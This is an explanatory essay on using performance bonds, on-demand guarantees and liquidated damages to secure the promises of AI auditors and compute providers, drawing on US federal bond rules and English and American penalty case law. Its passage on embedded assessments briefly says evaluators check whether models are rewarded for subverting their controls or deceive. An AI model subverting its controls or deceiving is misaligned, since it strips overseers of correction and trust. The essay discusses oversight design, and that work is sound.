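# Performance bonds and liquidated damages as a model for collateral from AI auditors and compute providers

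## The two instruments and the problem they would have to solve

A performance bond is a promise by a third party, usually an insurance company, to finish a contractor's work or pay for it, up to a fixed sum, if the contractor defaults. Liquidated damages are a sum or daily rate that the parties to a contract agree in advance for a particular failure, most often lateness. Builders and governments use both, often in the same contract. AI auditors, who check an AI company's systems and safety claims, and compute providers, who rent out the processors that AI runs on, also make promises that other people rely on. Whether bonds and liquidated damages could hold them to those promises depends largely on what a claimant would have to prove, and also on whether anyone knows who the auditor or provider is, what it owns and what it could gain by cheating.

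### Bonds, deposits, insurance and agreed damages

A bond has three parties. The Federal Acquisition Regulation's *28.001 Definitions* (2026), from the rulebook for US government purchasing, calls them the principal (the supplier), who owes the work; the obligee (the beneficiary), who is to receive it; and the surety, who answers for the principal. The "penal sum" is the most the surety can have to pay and, despite its name, is not a punishment. The current edition of these definitions took effect on 13 March 2026 and may not last. George Mason University's *The Revolutionary Overhaul of the Federal Acquisition Regulation* (2026) describes the most thorough rewrite of the rulebook in over 40 years, which agencies already apply through official deviations while formal rulemaking continues.

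Suppose a town hires a builder to put up a school for $10 million by 1 September. The builder buys a bond with a penal sum of $10 million, and the contract sets liquidated damages of $3,000 for each day of delay, roughly the daily cost of temporary classrooms. If the builder finishes 20 days late, it owes the town $60,000 and the surety is not involved. If the builder instead goes bankrupt halfway, the town has paid $5 million and has $5 million left, but another firm wants $6.5 million to finish. The surety covers the missing $1.5 million if the town follows the bond's claims procedure. Some sureties finish the job themselves. The North Carolina Department of Insurance's *Surety Bonds* describes the surety as taking over the supplier's responsibilities and completing the project. Either way, the surety then tries to recover its money from the builder, which is called recourse.

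A cash deposit would do part of the same job with the builder's own money. US federal rules allow this, since their definition of the penal sum also covers security that a supplier pledges in place of a surety. A deposit is easy to collect, but to cover a $1.5 million shortfall the builder would have had to leave $1.5 million idle from the first day, and no outsider would have checked the builder's finances before work began. The town could also hold back part of each payment. This requires no capital up front, but at 5 percent the town would have held only $250,000 when the builder failed.

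A surety bond resembles insurance but works differently. An insurer expects some of its customers to have accidents and sets premiums to cover them. A surety runs something closer to a credit check on the contractor and issues the bond "with the expectation that no losses will occur", as a US federal appeals court put it in *Greystone* (2011), quoted in an American Bar Association chapter. The same passage notes that the bond protects only the project's owner, not the contractor. An insurer also has no right to reclaim a payout from its own customer. *The Distinction Between Suretyship and Insurance*, a law firm's guide, explains that sureties generally make the contractor and related people or companies sign an agreement to repay them. Despite these differences, some states, including Colorado, hold sureties to the insurer's duty of good faith towards claimants, but the Indiana Court of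 Appeals refused to do so in *Posterity Scholar House LP v. FCCI Ins. Co* (2023).

Liquidated damages fix what the supplier owes, but they involve no third party and set no money aside, so the customer still has to collect, most easily by deducting the sum from an unpaid bill. The Federal Acquisition Regulation's *11.501 Policy* (2026) confines them to contracts where late performance would probably hurt the government and where the damage would be hard or impossible to estimate accurately or prove. The rate has to be a reasonable forecast of the harm, and officials may set more than one rate if they expect the harm to change during the contract. Courts also limit the size of such sums under the penalty rule.

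### What AI auditors and compute providers owe

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) defines the auditor's job as verifying the safety and security claims of the most advanced AI developers, and evaluating their systems and practices against relevant standards, with deep access to non-public information. Some of this work has begun. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four outside assessors, Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and the nonprofit research lab Transluce. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes six weeks of access from early December to review the company's internal tests for behaviour such as deception, with a public report at the end. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a larger assessment, with six people on site for four months. They will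 examine whether training rewards a model for subverting its controls, whether tests can elicit such behaviour, whether it happens when OpenAI uses its models internally, and whether the model's visible reasoning would reveal it.

A contract could make each of these an obligation. The auditor might then deliver its report late, skip a test it had agreed to run, or hide a conflict of interest. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to disclose their financial relationships, and Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) requires that evaluators hold no equity in the company they evaluate. The auditor might also do everything on the list, but badly.

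Compute providers range from operators of large data centres to people with one graphics card. A provider can deliver capacity months late, or deliver it on time and then suffer outages. *A Compute Center Anyone Can Join* (Lin and Zhang, 2026) proposes a market for computation on privately owned machines and notes that home computers sleep and disconnect. If three such machines each worked 90 percent of the time and failed independently, at least one would be working 99.9 percent of the time, but real machines do not fail independently.

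Providers that sell access to a model can also swap it for a cheaper one. *KBF* (2026), a paper on detecting such swaps, describes how customers pay a reseller for an advertised model but cannot directly verify which model the reseller uses to answer them.

A provider might also promise to check who its customers are before renting them large amounts of computing power, and then fail to check. Unlike the other promises, this one protects outsiders and does nothing for the customer. If a bond protects only the party it names, somebody has to decide who that party is. Audits raise the same problem, because a developer that has just received a clean report has little reason to complain that the auditor was careless. A regulator might be a better beneficiary than the customer or the developer.

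### Breach, cause and amount

Someone who sues over a broken promise normally has to prove three things. If the roof of the new school leaks onto the library, the town has to show that the builder broke the contract, say by using the wrong roofing material. It also has to show that this material, rather than a blocked gutter, let the water in. Finally, it has to show what the ruined books were worth.

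Agreed damages remove the last of these, because the contract already contains the figure. They also remove much of the argument about cause, because a town that claims $3,000 a day does not have to trace any particular expense to the delay, though the builder can still object that the town itself held up the work. This makes agreed damages attractive for AI, since nobody could say with much precision how much a late safety report harms the public, and the US policy on liquidated damages is meant for uncertain losses of that sort.

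The claimant must still prove the breach, and a bond does not help with this either. Gould, in a paper on project security for the University of Vienna, explains that a guarantor becomes liable only if someone has breached the underlying contract. Bruner and O'Connor, in *Suretyship*, quote the American Institute of Architects' standard bond, under which the surety has no obligation if the contractor performs. (A bank's on-demand guarantee pays without proof of default, so any dispute over the default comes after payment.) An ordinary bond therefore adds a solvent payer, but the claimant has to prove the same case. A breach would be much harder to prove for some obligations of auditors and compute providers than for others.

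| Failure | What would show the breach |
|---|---|
| Late audit report | The calendar |
| Skipped test | The agreed list of tests, set against the auditor's records |
| Undisclosed conflict | Evidence of the financial tie, if anyone finds it |
| Careless audit | Expert judgment of largely confidential work |
| Late capacity | The calendar and a count of working processors |
| Downtime | Monitoring logs |
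| Substituted model | Statistical tests on many responses |
| Unscreened customer | The provider's own files |

Model substitution falls between the easy cases and the hard ones. A provider that swaps only some of its responses cannot be caught from any single response, and honest providers also differ among themselves because they run the same model with different settings. *API-TAIL* (2026), from TokenRhythm Technologies, describes a test that scores 200 responses by how surprising each would be if the advertised model had written it, adjusts for settings that shift the whole batch, and counts the responses that still look wrong. Any such test has a detection rate, the chance of catching a cheat, and a false-flag rate, the chance of accusing an honest supplier. When a tenth of the responses came from a cheaper or older model, the detection rate was 33, 69, 89 and 100 percent in the four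 main set-ups. In another case, a tenth of the responses came from the previous release of the same model, running on its developer's own platform, and the test caught essentially none of the cheating.

The false-flag rate never exceeded 6.9 percent across the 26 honest services. That is good for a test that costs under 16 cents in access charges, but too high for automatic damages. If a contract treated every flag as a breach, an honest provider tested daily at the 6.9 percent rate would pay damages about twice a month.

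Careless auditing is even harder to prove, partly because outsiders cannot see the work. METR, a nonprofit evaluator, studied how much AI is speeding up research at Anthropic. METR reports in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that it could share its main conclusions freely, but that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Much of that evidence also had several plausible interpretations. To judge whether METR had been careful, a court or surety would need the redacted material and experts who could say which interpretations a competent evaluator could have reached.

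A later disaster would not settle whether an auditor had done the job properly. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests on a finished model shortly before release could not have caught several recent incidents, because they arose much earlier in development. An auditor contracted to test only the finished model could have done flawless work and still missed them all. A wrong verdict does not show carelessness either. *Sealing the Audit-Runtime Gap for LLM Skills* (2026) simulates auditors who post a stake, vote on add-ons for language models and forfeit money when they vote wrongly. An auditor who was right 80 percent of the time ended 600 rounds at a loss when the forfeit was large, while one who was right only 65 percent of the time still made money when it was small. The paper warns that large forfeits would lead honest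 auditors to avoid difficult cases, where audits are presumably most useful.

More collateral will not deter a shortcut that the check fails to detect. Qazi (2026) proves this in *A Repeated-Game Framework for Incentives in Decentralized Infrastructure Protocols* for networks that punish suppliers based on a pass-or-fail result. In these networks, no stake or reward schedule will deter a profitable shortcut that does not raise the supplier's chance of failing. An auditor who skims the evidence but writes a convincing report may be taking such a shortcut.

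### Unknown suppliers and unbounded assets

Two further conditions could make a bond ineffective even where breach is easy to show. One is that the supplier is pseudonymous, known only by an account or cryptographic key that it can abandon and replace. In Lin and Zhang's market, every worker signs with such a key, and anyone can generate more. A worker whom the auditors catch cheating loses its collateral and its place, but it can return at no cost under a new key, starting again with zero collateral.

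A surety can do little with a supplier like this, which has no accounts to inspect, nobody to sign the repayment agreement, and nobody to pursue afterwards. The remaining option is money that the beneficiary or the network already holds, either a deposit or a retained payment. Lin and Zhang choose retained payments. The network withholds each worker's earnings for a period, seven days in their main example, and keeps them if it confirms cheating.

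The other condition is unbounded assets. It exists when no one can list or limit the supplier's wealth, outside gains or possible liability, so no one can judge whether a bond is large enough. It takes three forms.

Assets may be impossible to find or verify. A surety loses money only when neither the supplier nor those who signed the repayment agreement can reimburse it, so it depends on wealth that it can locate and reach. Hidden wealth also makes it hard for the beneficiary to judge how much a forfeited bond would hurt the supplier.

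A cheater's gains may come from outside the contract. Lin and Zhang assume that a cheating worker saves at most the payment for the job, which is reasonable if cheating means running a smaller model to save electricity. Under their figures, a worker who does 2,000 jobs a day has 14,000 payments at risk after a week. Auditors who catch 90 percent of the cheats they examine then need to check only about one job in 12,600, because the expected forfeit on a dishonest job equals one payment. But if a third party offers the worker ten payments to tamper with an answer, tampering becomes profitable. Qazi's model allows for such outside revenue, and the stake has to rise with it. An auditor would have a similar incentive if it secretly held shares in the developer, because a favourable report might raise their value by far more than any audit fee.

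Finally, the harm may exceed any bond the supplier could buy. Brundage and colleagues want audits to cover the use of AI in cyberattacks and the theft of models, and the damage from either could far exceed an auditor's assets. Lawyers and economists call such a supplier judgment-proof because it has too little to pay for the harm it causes. Tying the bond to the contract price, as in the school example, would not help much. Transluce is taking no payment for its pilot at OpenAI, so a bond at 100 percent of the price would be $0.

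These conditions can occur separately. A claimant could find METR or Apollo Research, but the harm that a careless assessment might let through has no obvious limit. The owner of a home graphics card who uses a disposable key may put at risk only the few cents that a customer paid for a summary. But Lin and Zhang point out that such an owner can read the prompts sent to the machine, and the value of those prompts to someone else depends on what the customer typed.

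## What the legal texts say about performance bonds

### Getting a bond

The surety's credit check starts with several years of the contractor's accounts, preferably checked by an outside accountant, and a list of every job in progress. The surety asks which jobs the contractor has finished, whether it made money on them and whether it paid its subcontractors on time. It also asks whether the contractor has the people and equipment for another job. A builder that has never handled a job above $3 million will have trouble getting a bond for a $10 million school, even if its accounts are healthy.

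From this the surety sets one limit for any single job and another for all the contractor's bonded work. A rule of thumb in the American trade is that the second limit is ten to twenty times working capital, which is cash and other short-term assets minus the bills due within a year. A contractor with $1 million of working capital could carry $10 million to $20 million of bonded work. The premium is usually about 1 to 3 percent of the contract price, and the rate tends to fall as jobs get larger.

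An established data-centre operator could go through this process fairly easily, since it has accounts, equipment and a record of deliveries. An AI auditor would be a more unusual applicant, because auditors such as METR and Transluce are young nonprofits and sureties have no long-term data on how often AI audits go wrong.

The contractor also signs the repayment agreement (the indemnity agreement) before the surety issues the bond. The owners of a small or medium-sized firm usually have to sign it personally, and often their spouses do too, since an owner could otherwise move the family house into a spouse's name. Those who sign (the indemnitors) owe the surety its legal and investigation costs as well as whatever it pays out. They typically also promise to open their books and to hand over cash as security once a claim arrives, even if the surety has paid nothing yet.

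Most of these agreements also let the surety decide whether to settle a claim. American courts generally enforce this term, so a contractor may have to reimburse the surety for a good-faith settlement even if the contractor could have defeated the claim. False accusations can therefore be expensive for honest suppliers. Suppose a customer wrongly accuses a compute provider of substituting a cheaper model and claims $400,000. The surety might settle for $150,000 because a trial would cost more, and the provider or its founders would then owe the surety $150,000 plus its legal fees.

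### What a beneficiary must do before the surety pays

The standard US federal performance bond is Standard Form 25, the General Services Administration's *Performance Bond* (2023). The contractor and surety bind themselves to the United States for a penal sum, and the obligation becomes void if the contractor does everything the contract requires, including any authorized changes. The surety waives notice of those changes. Without such a waiver, a surety could argue that a change it never agreed to had released it from the bond, since suretyship law often protects a guarantor whose risk grows without its consent.

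Officials still need the surety's consent to some changes, according to *Part 28—Bonds and Insurance* (2025), the law firm Schwabe's marked-up comparison of the old and new federal rules on bonds. When the government is not asking for an additional bond, officials need consent for new work outside the original scope, or for a price change of more than 25 percent or $50,000. Contracts with AI auditors would probably require this consent often, because an evaluator that finds something odd in the first month will want to run tests that the contract didn't list.

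Standard Form 25 has no claims procedure. When a contractor fails, the contracting officer terminates the contract for default and looks to the surety, which may propose to finish the work under a separate takeover agreement. Private owners in the United States more often use the American Institute of Architects' A312 bond, and its 2010 edition has a fixed sequence:

1. The owner notifies the contractor and the surety that it is considering declaring a default. If the owner has not asked for a meeting, the surety can request one within five business days, and the meeting normally takes place within ten business days of the notice.
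2. The owner declares the default, terminates the contract and notifies the surety.
3. The owner agrees to put the unpaid balance of the contract price towards finishing the work, by paying it to the surety or to a replacement contractor.

The owner must also have met its own obligations under the contract, such as paying on time. An owner that skips the first notice loses its claim only to the extent that the surety can show the omission harmed the surety. The other two steps have no such exception. American courts can be strict about the declaration of default. In *L&A Contracting v. Southern Concrete Services* (1994), the bond was worded differently but also required the beneficiary to declare a default. The beneficiary had complained in letters about its concrete supplier's performance but had never clearly declared the supplier in default, so a federal appeals court held that the surety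 owed nothing.

The A312 bond is a poor remedy for small failures because it requires the customer to terminate the contract. A customer whose rented processors go down for six hours wants some money back, which liquidated damages provide, rather than an end to a two-year contract. This kind of bond is useful when the provider has collapsed or has performed so badly that the customer would leave anyway.

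It also fits badly with a careless audit, because the carelessness would probably come to light after the auditor had delivered its report and collected its fee. With no work left to terminate, it is unclear how the beneficiary would meet the second condition. The deadline for suing might also have passed. The A312 form gives the owner two years to sue from the declaration of default, the day the contractor stopped working or the surety's refusal to perform, whichever comes first. If an auditor finished in January 2027 and its mistake surfaced in March 2029, the claim would be too late.

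### The surety's choices

Once the owner has met the conditions, the surety under an A312 bond can do one of four things. With the owner's consent, it can keep the original contractor on the job, often by lending the contractor money or paying its bills. It can take over the work and hire people to finish it. It can find a replacement contractor to sign a new contract with the owner, and pay the extra cost. Or it can decline to complete the work, investigate, and either pay what it thinks it owes or deny the claim with reasons.

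The penal sum, which is the bond's face value, limits the surety's liability unless the surety takes over the project. A surety that takes over a $10 million project could therefore lose more than the penal sum if the work goes badly, which makes takeovers less attractive. If the surety does nothing, the owner can send a further demand, and the surety is itself in default seven days after receiving it.

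Replacing a failed compute provider might be fairly simple if other firms have the right processors free. The extra cost would depend on how far rental prices had moved since the original contract. Replacing an auditor halfway through would be harder. The new evaluators would need the developer's permission to see confidential systems, and the developer might have chosen the first firm partly because it trusted that firm with them. The surety would probably pay money instead, and the parties would have to argue over the value of a half-finished audit.

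Only the owner and its successors can claim under the A312 form. If an AI developer hired an auditor on these terms, a member of the public harmed by the developer's model would have no claim on the bond. When a bank lends for a building, though, the surety can attach a "dual obligee rider", a short amendment that gives the bank its own right to claim. A similar rider could give a regulator the right to claim on an auditor's bond, if a surety agreed to it.

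Contractors on federal projects buy payment bonds alongside performance bonds to protect subcontractors, workers and suppliers. Federal law lets these parties sue on the payment bond themselves, although they have no contract with the government. They need this right because the law does not let them place a lien on a federal building. Legislators who wanted to let outsiders claim against an AI auditor could cite this as a precedent, although a subcontractor with an unpaid invoice has a much easier case to prove than someone harmed by a model that an auditor passed.

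### A default in numbers

Suppose a company hires a builder to put up a data centre for $10 million, with a bond for the full price. The builder stops work after the company has paid it $6 million. The best bid to finish the work is $5.5 million. The surety covers the shortfall, as with the school:

$5.5 million − ($10 million − $6 million) = $1.5 million

Under the A312 form, the surety also owes any liquidated damages. If the contract set these at $3,000 a day and the replacement contractor finished 60 days late, the surety would owe another $180,000.

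The company's protection depends on the size of the bond and the timing of its payments. English bonds are usually for about 10 percent of the price. A $1 million bond would leave the company $500,000 short, before any damages for delay. If the company had paid $7 million for work on which only $6 million was due, it would have $3 million left and the gap would be $2.5 million. The surety would object that the company had caused $1 million of that gap by paying early.

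Compute customers often pay in advance. A customer that prepays because the contract calls for it has done nothing wrong, but it has no unpaid balance to put towards a replacement if the provider defaults. The surety would have to cover nearly the whole cost of buying the missing capacity elsewhere, so it would presumably charge more or ask for security.

After paying the $1.5 million, the surety seeks repayment from the indemnitors. If it has also spent $100,000 on investigators and lawyers, they owe it $1.6 million. It sells the builder's equipment for $300,000, collects $200,000 that other customers owe the builder, and gets $500,000 from the two owners' savings and houses. The surety recovers $1 million and loses $600,000.

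The two owners have lost $500,000 of their own money, even though they ran the business through a limited company. The prospect of such a loss provides most of a bond's deterrent effect on the supplier. The surety's payment compensates the customer, but the supplier has no reason to perform because of it unless the surety can take something from the supplier afterwards. If the owners had kept their savings in untraceable accounts, the customer would still have its data centre, and the surety would have lost $1.1 million.

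Sureties also have some priority over other creditors. In *Prairie State Bank v. United States* (1896), a contractor on a federal building had borrowed from a bank and promised it part of the money that the government was holding back. The contractor defaulted and the surety finished the building. The US Supreme Court ruled that the surety had a better claim to the retained money than the bank did. A surety for a compute provider would want the same protection, because providers that borrow heavily to buy processors may already have pledged the processors and their customers' payments to lenders.

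### Bonds on federal construction

The Miller Act of 1935 requires a performance bond and a payment bond for any federal construction contract above $150,000, according to the Federal Acquisition Regulation's *28.102-1 General* (2026). Officials can waive this requirement for work abroad when the contractor cannot practicably get a bond, and other laws allow further waivers. For contracts between $35,000 and $150,000, the official selects at least two ways to protect subcontractors and suppliers, such as a payment bond, a bank's letter of credit or an escrow account, and the contractor provides one of them. The contractor must provide the required bonds or other protection before starting work.

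The $150,000 figure does not rise with inflation. Every five years the government raises most of its purchasing thresholds, but Congress excluded the ones for bonds. The Federal Register's *Federal Acquisition Regulation* (2025), the final rule that made the latest adjustments on 1 October 2025, notes that officials had no authority to change the excluded thresholds. So as prices rise, the bond requirement applies to smaller and smaller projects.

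The penal sum of a performance bond is normally 100 percent of the original contract price, and it rises if the price does. The contracting officer can accept a smaller bond if it would be adequate. The original price includes optional extensions only if the government exercises them when it awards the contract. If the government has not fixed how much it will buy, the price is that of the minimum quantity, according to Schwabe's text of the rules. These details matter little for building a school but would matter a great deal for compute, where a customer might commit to $200,000 of processor time and then use $20 million, while the bond under the construction formula would start at $200,000.

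The surety must also be able to pay. A corporate surety for federal work in the United States has to be on a Treasury Department list, Circular 570, which gives each company's underwriting limit. Treasury sets that limit at a tenth of the company's capital and surplus, roughly what it owns beyond what it owes. A surety with $60 million in capital and surplus could write a bond of up to $6 million on its own. If the $10 million data centre were a federal project, that surety would need other sureties or reinsurers to cover the remaining $4 million, each within its own limit. Individuals can also act as sureties under separate rules, and some have pledged assets that turned out to be worthless.

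This system caps the loss from one default at a size the surety can survive. It would also limit how much of a very large harm a bond could cover. If AI auditors had to carry $5 billion bonds, a single approved surety would need $50 billion of capital and surplus to write one, or a group of companies would have to share it.

The continuing rewrite of the federal purchasing rules has changed little of this. GSA put the new text of Part 28, which covers bonds and insurance, into effect from 3 November 2025. The memorandum that did so, *FAR Class Deviation for FAR Part 28* (Koses, 2025), reports that the drafters kept all the part's content, with minimal deletions and no changes to the standard contract clauses. Many of the edits in Schwabe's comparison replace "shall" with "must". According to a summary by the law firm Wiley, *FAR Council Issues Second Round of FAR Overhaul Proposed Rules*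 (2026), the government published a proposed rule covering Part 28 on 18 September 2026, took comments until 19 October and gave no date for a final rule.

### The general bar on bonds for services

Under the Federal Acquisition Regulation's *28.103-1 General*, agencies generally may not require performance bonds outside construction. AI audits and compute rental are services, so this rule would cover them. An agency also cannot add a bond after awarding a contract, even if it comes to doubt the AI auditor it hired, unless the contract already called for a bond or a later modification makes one necessary.

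There are exceptions for contracts above the "simplified acquisition threshold", below which agencies can use quicker purchasing procedures. This threshold did rise in October 2025, from $250,000 to $350,000. A federal building job worth $200,000 therefore needs a bond, while a $300,000 service contract is too small even for the exceptions. Above the threshold, an official may require a bond if the government's interest makes it necessary. The Federal Acquisition Regulation's *28.103-2 Performance bonds* lists four situations that may justify one:

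| Situation | Possible AI case |
|---|---|
| The contractor receives government property or money to use in the work | An agency lends an auditor its own processors |
| The contractor merges with another firm or sells its assets to one, and the government wants assurance that the successor is financially sound | A larger company buys a compute provider in the middle of a contract |
| The government makes substantial progress payments before deliveries start | An agency pays towards a reserved cluster while the provider is still installing it |
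| The work is dismantling, demolition or removal | None that is obvious |

Compute fits this list better than auditing does. Access to a government model probably would not bring an auditor under the first exception, which covers contractors that hold government property. The federal rules on government property leave out intellectual property and software, which probably excludes the model's weights (the numbers that training produces), though a rack of processors would probably count. An official who wanted a bond from the auditor could still argue that it was necessary to protect the government's interest, because the four situations read like examples rather than a complete list.

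Officials sometimes require performance bonds for services, and GSA has a form for this, *Performance Bond For Other Than Construction Contracts* (2023). GSA's purchasing rules, in a version archived in 2024, let officials require a bond on some building-service contracts above $150,000 if they found it essential, and set the amount case by case. Two less common types of bond might suit AI better. An annual performance bond covers all of a supplier's bonded non-construction contracts with the government in a fiscal year, so an auditor could cover ten small engagements with one bond. An advance payment bond secures money that the government has paid up front, so it would apply fairly directly to a prepaid compute contract. Officials can ask for one only if the contract provides for advance payments and the supplier has given no performance bond.

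The rule comes without a stated reason. Cost is probably one reason, because suppliers add the premium to their prices and firms that cannot get a bond drop out of the bidding. An agency can also replace the supplier of many services more easily than it can finish a half-built bridge. Even where a bond is allowed, the official must decide independently whether the supplier is fit for the work and cannot rely on the surety's approval alone.

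This bar applies only to federal agencies. A private AI developer can ask its auditor for a bond, and a start-up can ask its compute provider for one. A legislature could also require bonds by statute, as Congress did for builders. Any of them would have to persuade sureties to write a kind of bond that the federal government, the country's largest buyer, seldom asks for.

### On-demand guarantees

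The beneficiary of an on-demand guarantee does not have to prove its case before the bank pays. The wording of bonds is often old and unclear, so English courts have had to decide whether the parties signed an on-demand guarantee or an ordinary guarantee. In *Trafalgar House v General Surety* (1996), the House of Lords held that a bond on a building subcontract was an ordinary guarantee, so the main contractor had to prove its loss. The Court of Appeal had read the same bond as payable on demand.

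The leading English case on these guarantees is *Edward Owen Engineering v Barclays Bank International* (1978). Edward Owen, an English company, agreed to supply and put up greenhouses in Libya. It arranged a guarantee of about £50,000, a tenth of the price. A Libyan bank promised to pay the buyer, Barclays promised to pay the Libyan bank on demand without proof or conditions, and Edward Owen promised to reimburse Barclays. The buyer then failed to provide the letter of credit that the contract required as assurance of payment, so Edward Owen refused to continue, and the buyer claimed on the guarantee anyway.

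Edward Owen asked the court to stop Barclays from paying. It had a good argument that the buyer was in breach, but the Court of Appeal refused. The judges held that the bank's promise was separate from the greenhouse contract, and that the bank had to pay unless there was clear fraud that it knew about. Lord Denning, the senior judge, compared the guarantee to a promissory note payable on demand. He recognised that this exposed exporters to unfair demands, and suggested that they would raise their prices to cover the risk, so the guarantee would work like a discount for the buyer.

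Fraud is very hard to show in time. The supplier has to act before the bank pays, usually within days, and a buyer who honestly but wrongly believes it has a claim is not committing fraud. Courts in Singapore will also stop an unconscionable demand, which gives suppliers more protection than English law does. Exporters can also buy insurance against unfair demands, including from the British government's export credit agency.

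A supplier can sue to recover money that a buyer has collected under an on-demand guarantee. In *Cargill v Bangladesh Sugar* (1998), the English Court of Appeal held that a buyer who collects more than its actual loss must normally return the excess. So the guarantee determines only who holds the money while the parties argue over who was right, and who has to sue, perhaps in a foreign country.

Many international guarantees adopt the International Chamber of Commerce's Uniform Rules for Demand Guarantees (URDG 758), which came into force in 2010. The rules apply only if the guarantee refers to them. A beneficiary demanding payment must state how the supplier broke the contract, unless the guarantee drops this requirement. The beneficiary does not have to prove the breach. The bank has five business days to check whether the documents appear to be in order. The rules do not define fraud and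 leave its definition to national courts.

A bank that issues such a guarantee cares much more about whether the supplier can reimburse it than about how well the supplier does its job. It often takes a cash deposit or reduces the supplier's credit line by the amount of the guarantee. This arrangement might help an auditor with cash and a short track record, but not an anonymous owner of a graphics card.

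For AI audits, an on-demand guarantee would remove the need to prove carelessness from confidential evidence, which is nearly impossible. But if the developer held the guarantee, it could punish an auditor for an unwelcome report. On a $2 million audit with a 10 percent guarantee, the developer could demand $200,000 the day after publication, and the auditor would have to sue its own client to recover it. Knowing this, an auditor might soften the report. A regulator would be a safer beneficiary, though an auditor that often criticised companies the regulator favoured might still worry.

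The parties can reduce the risk of unfair calls by requiring another document with the demand, such as an arbitrator's decision or a certificate from an independent expert. If they require an arbitrator's decision, the beneficiary must first prove its case, but it doesn't have to worry about whether the supplier can pay. A certificate would work well for late delivery of compute capacity. An independent monitor could count the working processors on the delivery date and certify the number, and the bank would only have to compare it with the number in the guarantee.

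## What courts allow in liquidated damages

### The old penal bond

In sixteenth-century England, a merchant who promised to deliver a cargo of wool might also sign a bond for £200, which became void if he delivered on time. If he was a day late, he owed the whole £200. The sum could be far above any likely loss, and because the holder of the bond sued for a debt, he did not have to prove that the delay had caused him any loss.

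The common-law courts enforced these bonds as written. The Court of Chancery, which could grant relief from harsh legal rights, treated them only as security and stopped the holder from collecting on the bond if the debtor paid the actual damages with interest and costs. According to the UK Supreme Court's judgment in *Cavendish Square Holding BV v Talal El Makdessi* (2015), statutes of 1696 and 1705 let the common-law courts do much the same, and judges had made the new procedure compulsory by the end of the eighteenth century.

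Standard Form 25 keeps the old wording, in which the surety's debt becomes void if the contractor performs, but that wording no longer has its old effect. Under section 356(2) of the *Restatement (Second) of Contracts* (1981), a summary of American contract law that courts often follow, the beneficiary can't enforce a penalty in a bond beyond the loss that the default caused. If the builder of the $10 million data centre defaults and leaves a shortfall of $1.5 million, the owner can't keep the other $8.5 million of the bond.

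### Forecasting the loss

As penal bonds became rarer, people had the same argument about ordinary contracts that fixed damages in advance. In *Clydebank* (1905), a Scottish shipbuilder had agreed to pay £500 for each week it was late delivering warships to Spain. The builder argued that Spain had lost nothing, because ships delivered on time would have sunk with the rest of its fleet in the war of 1898. The House of Lords upheld the clause, even though the contract called the sum a penalty. A navy makes no profit from a warship, so Spain could hardly have proved its loss from the delay. A regulator would have similar difficulty proving its loss from a late safety report.

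The best-known English test comes from *Dunlop* (1915). Dunlop sold tyres to a garage, which agreed not to resell them below the list price and to pay £5 for each tyre sold in breach of the agreement. One of the judges, Lord Dunedin, offered four guides:

- A sum is a penalty if it is extravagant compared with the greatest loss that the breach could cause.
- It is a penalty if the breach is a failure to pay money and the sum is larger than the unpaid debt.
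- It is presumably a penalty if the same sum is due for breaches of very different gravity.
- It is not a penalty merely because nobody could estimate the loss precisely.

Dunlop won, although it lost nothing directly when a dealer sold a tyre a shilling too cheaply. Lord Atkinson explained that Dunlop was protecting its whole network of dealers, which widespread undercutting would have disrupted.

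Later courts applied Lord Dunedin's guides almost like a statute. Under them, if an audit contract charged $50,000 for any breach, whether the auditor hid a conflict of interest or sent an appendix two days late, the charge would be presumed a penalty because the same sum applied to serious and trivial breaches. Setting a separate sum for each would be safer.

Under section 356(1), American courts also require agreed damages to be reasonable in light of the anticipated or actual loss and the difficulty of proving it. If the sum is unreasonably large, the court refuses to enforce the clause, and the customer has to prove its loss in the ordinary way. A customer that sets the daily rate too high can therefore end up worse off than one that set a modest rate.

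In *Priebe & Sons v. United States* (1947), the leading case on federal contracts, the U.S. Supreme Court considered a wartime contract to supply dried eggs for England and Russia. The government could call for delivery on any day in a ten-day period starting on 18 May 1942. The supplier had to have the eggs inspected and ready by 18 May, or lose 10 cents a pound. It finished the inspections on 22 May, but the government didn't ask for any eggs until 26 May, and the supplier shipped them on time. The government later noticed the dates on the inspection certificates and deducted the 10 cents a pound.

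The Court held, by five votes to four, that the deduction was a penalty. Another clause already covered late deliveries, so this one could apply only when the eggs had arrived on time and the government had lost nothing. The Court called it "an added spur to performance", which courts do not enforce. It judged the clause by what the parties could foresee when they signed, and this breach could never have caused a loss. The clause would not have failed merely because the government's actual loss turned out smaller than the agreed sum.

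Justice Black, dissenting, thought that late certificates could harm the government, because railway wagons and ships were scarce and officials needed to know that the eggs were ready before arranging transport. The majority might have agreed if the contract had required the supplier to tell the government when the certificates were ready, since officials could then have planned shipments around them. But officials didn't learn that the certificates were late until long after the eggs had gone.

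### A legitimate interest

English law now gives the parties more freedom to set the consequences of a breach. Talal El Makdessi had sold part of his Middle Eastern advertising group and promised not to compete with it. If he broke this promise, he would lose the later instalments of the price, and the buyer could buy his remaining shares at a price that excluded goodwill, the value of the firm's reputation and client relationships. He broke the promise, then argued that these terms were penalties because they bore no relation to the buyer's loss.

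The UK Supreme Court enforced both. It held that a term is a penalty if it imposes a detriment "out of all proportion to any legitimate interest" that the innocent party has in performance. A customer may try to deter a breach, and its interest may go beyond compensation, but it may not simply punish a supplier. Here, the buyer had paid for a business that depended on its founder's loyalty. Even a small breach showed that the buyer could no longer rely on him, and no court could measure how much value the business had then lost.

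A customer could make a similar argument about an auditor's independence. Suppose an auditor secretly owns shares in the developer but writes the same report it would have written without them. The customer may not be able to show any loss from the shareholding, but it has good reason to distrust the whole report. An English court might accept a substantial agreed sum for hiding the shares, while an American court would be more likely to ask what loss the customer had expected.

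In the same judgment, the Court upheld an £85 parking charge even though the car park's operator, ParkingEye, admitted that it had lost nothing. Barry Beavis had left his car for two hours and 56 minutes in a car park that was free for two hours. The Court allowed the charge because the charge kept spaces free for the shops' customers and paid for running the scheme. The amount was also close to what local councils charged, and ParkingEye could not have charged whatever it liked.

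The Court took into account the landowner's interests as well as ParkingEye's, and noted that the scheme served shoppers and the public. This reasoning could help a standards body that hires AI auditors for other people, because the body might lose nothing itself from a bad audit but would still have an interest in audits that others could trust.

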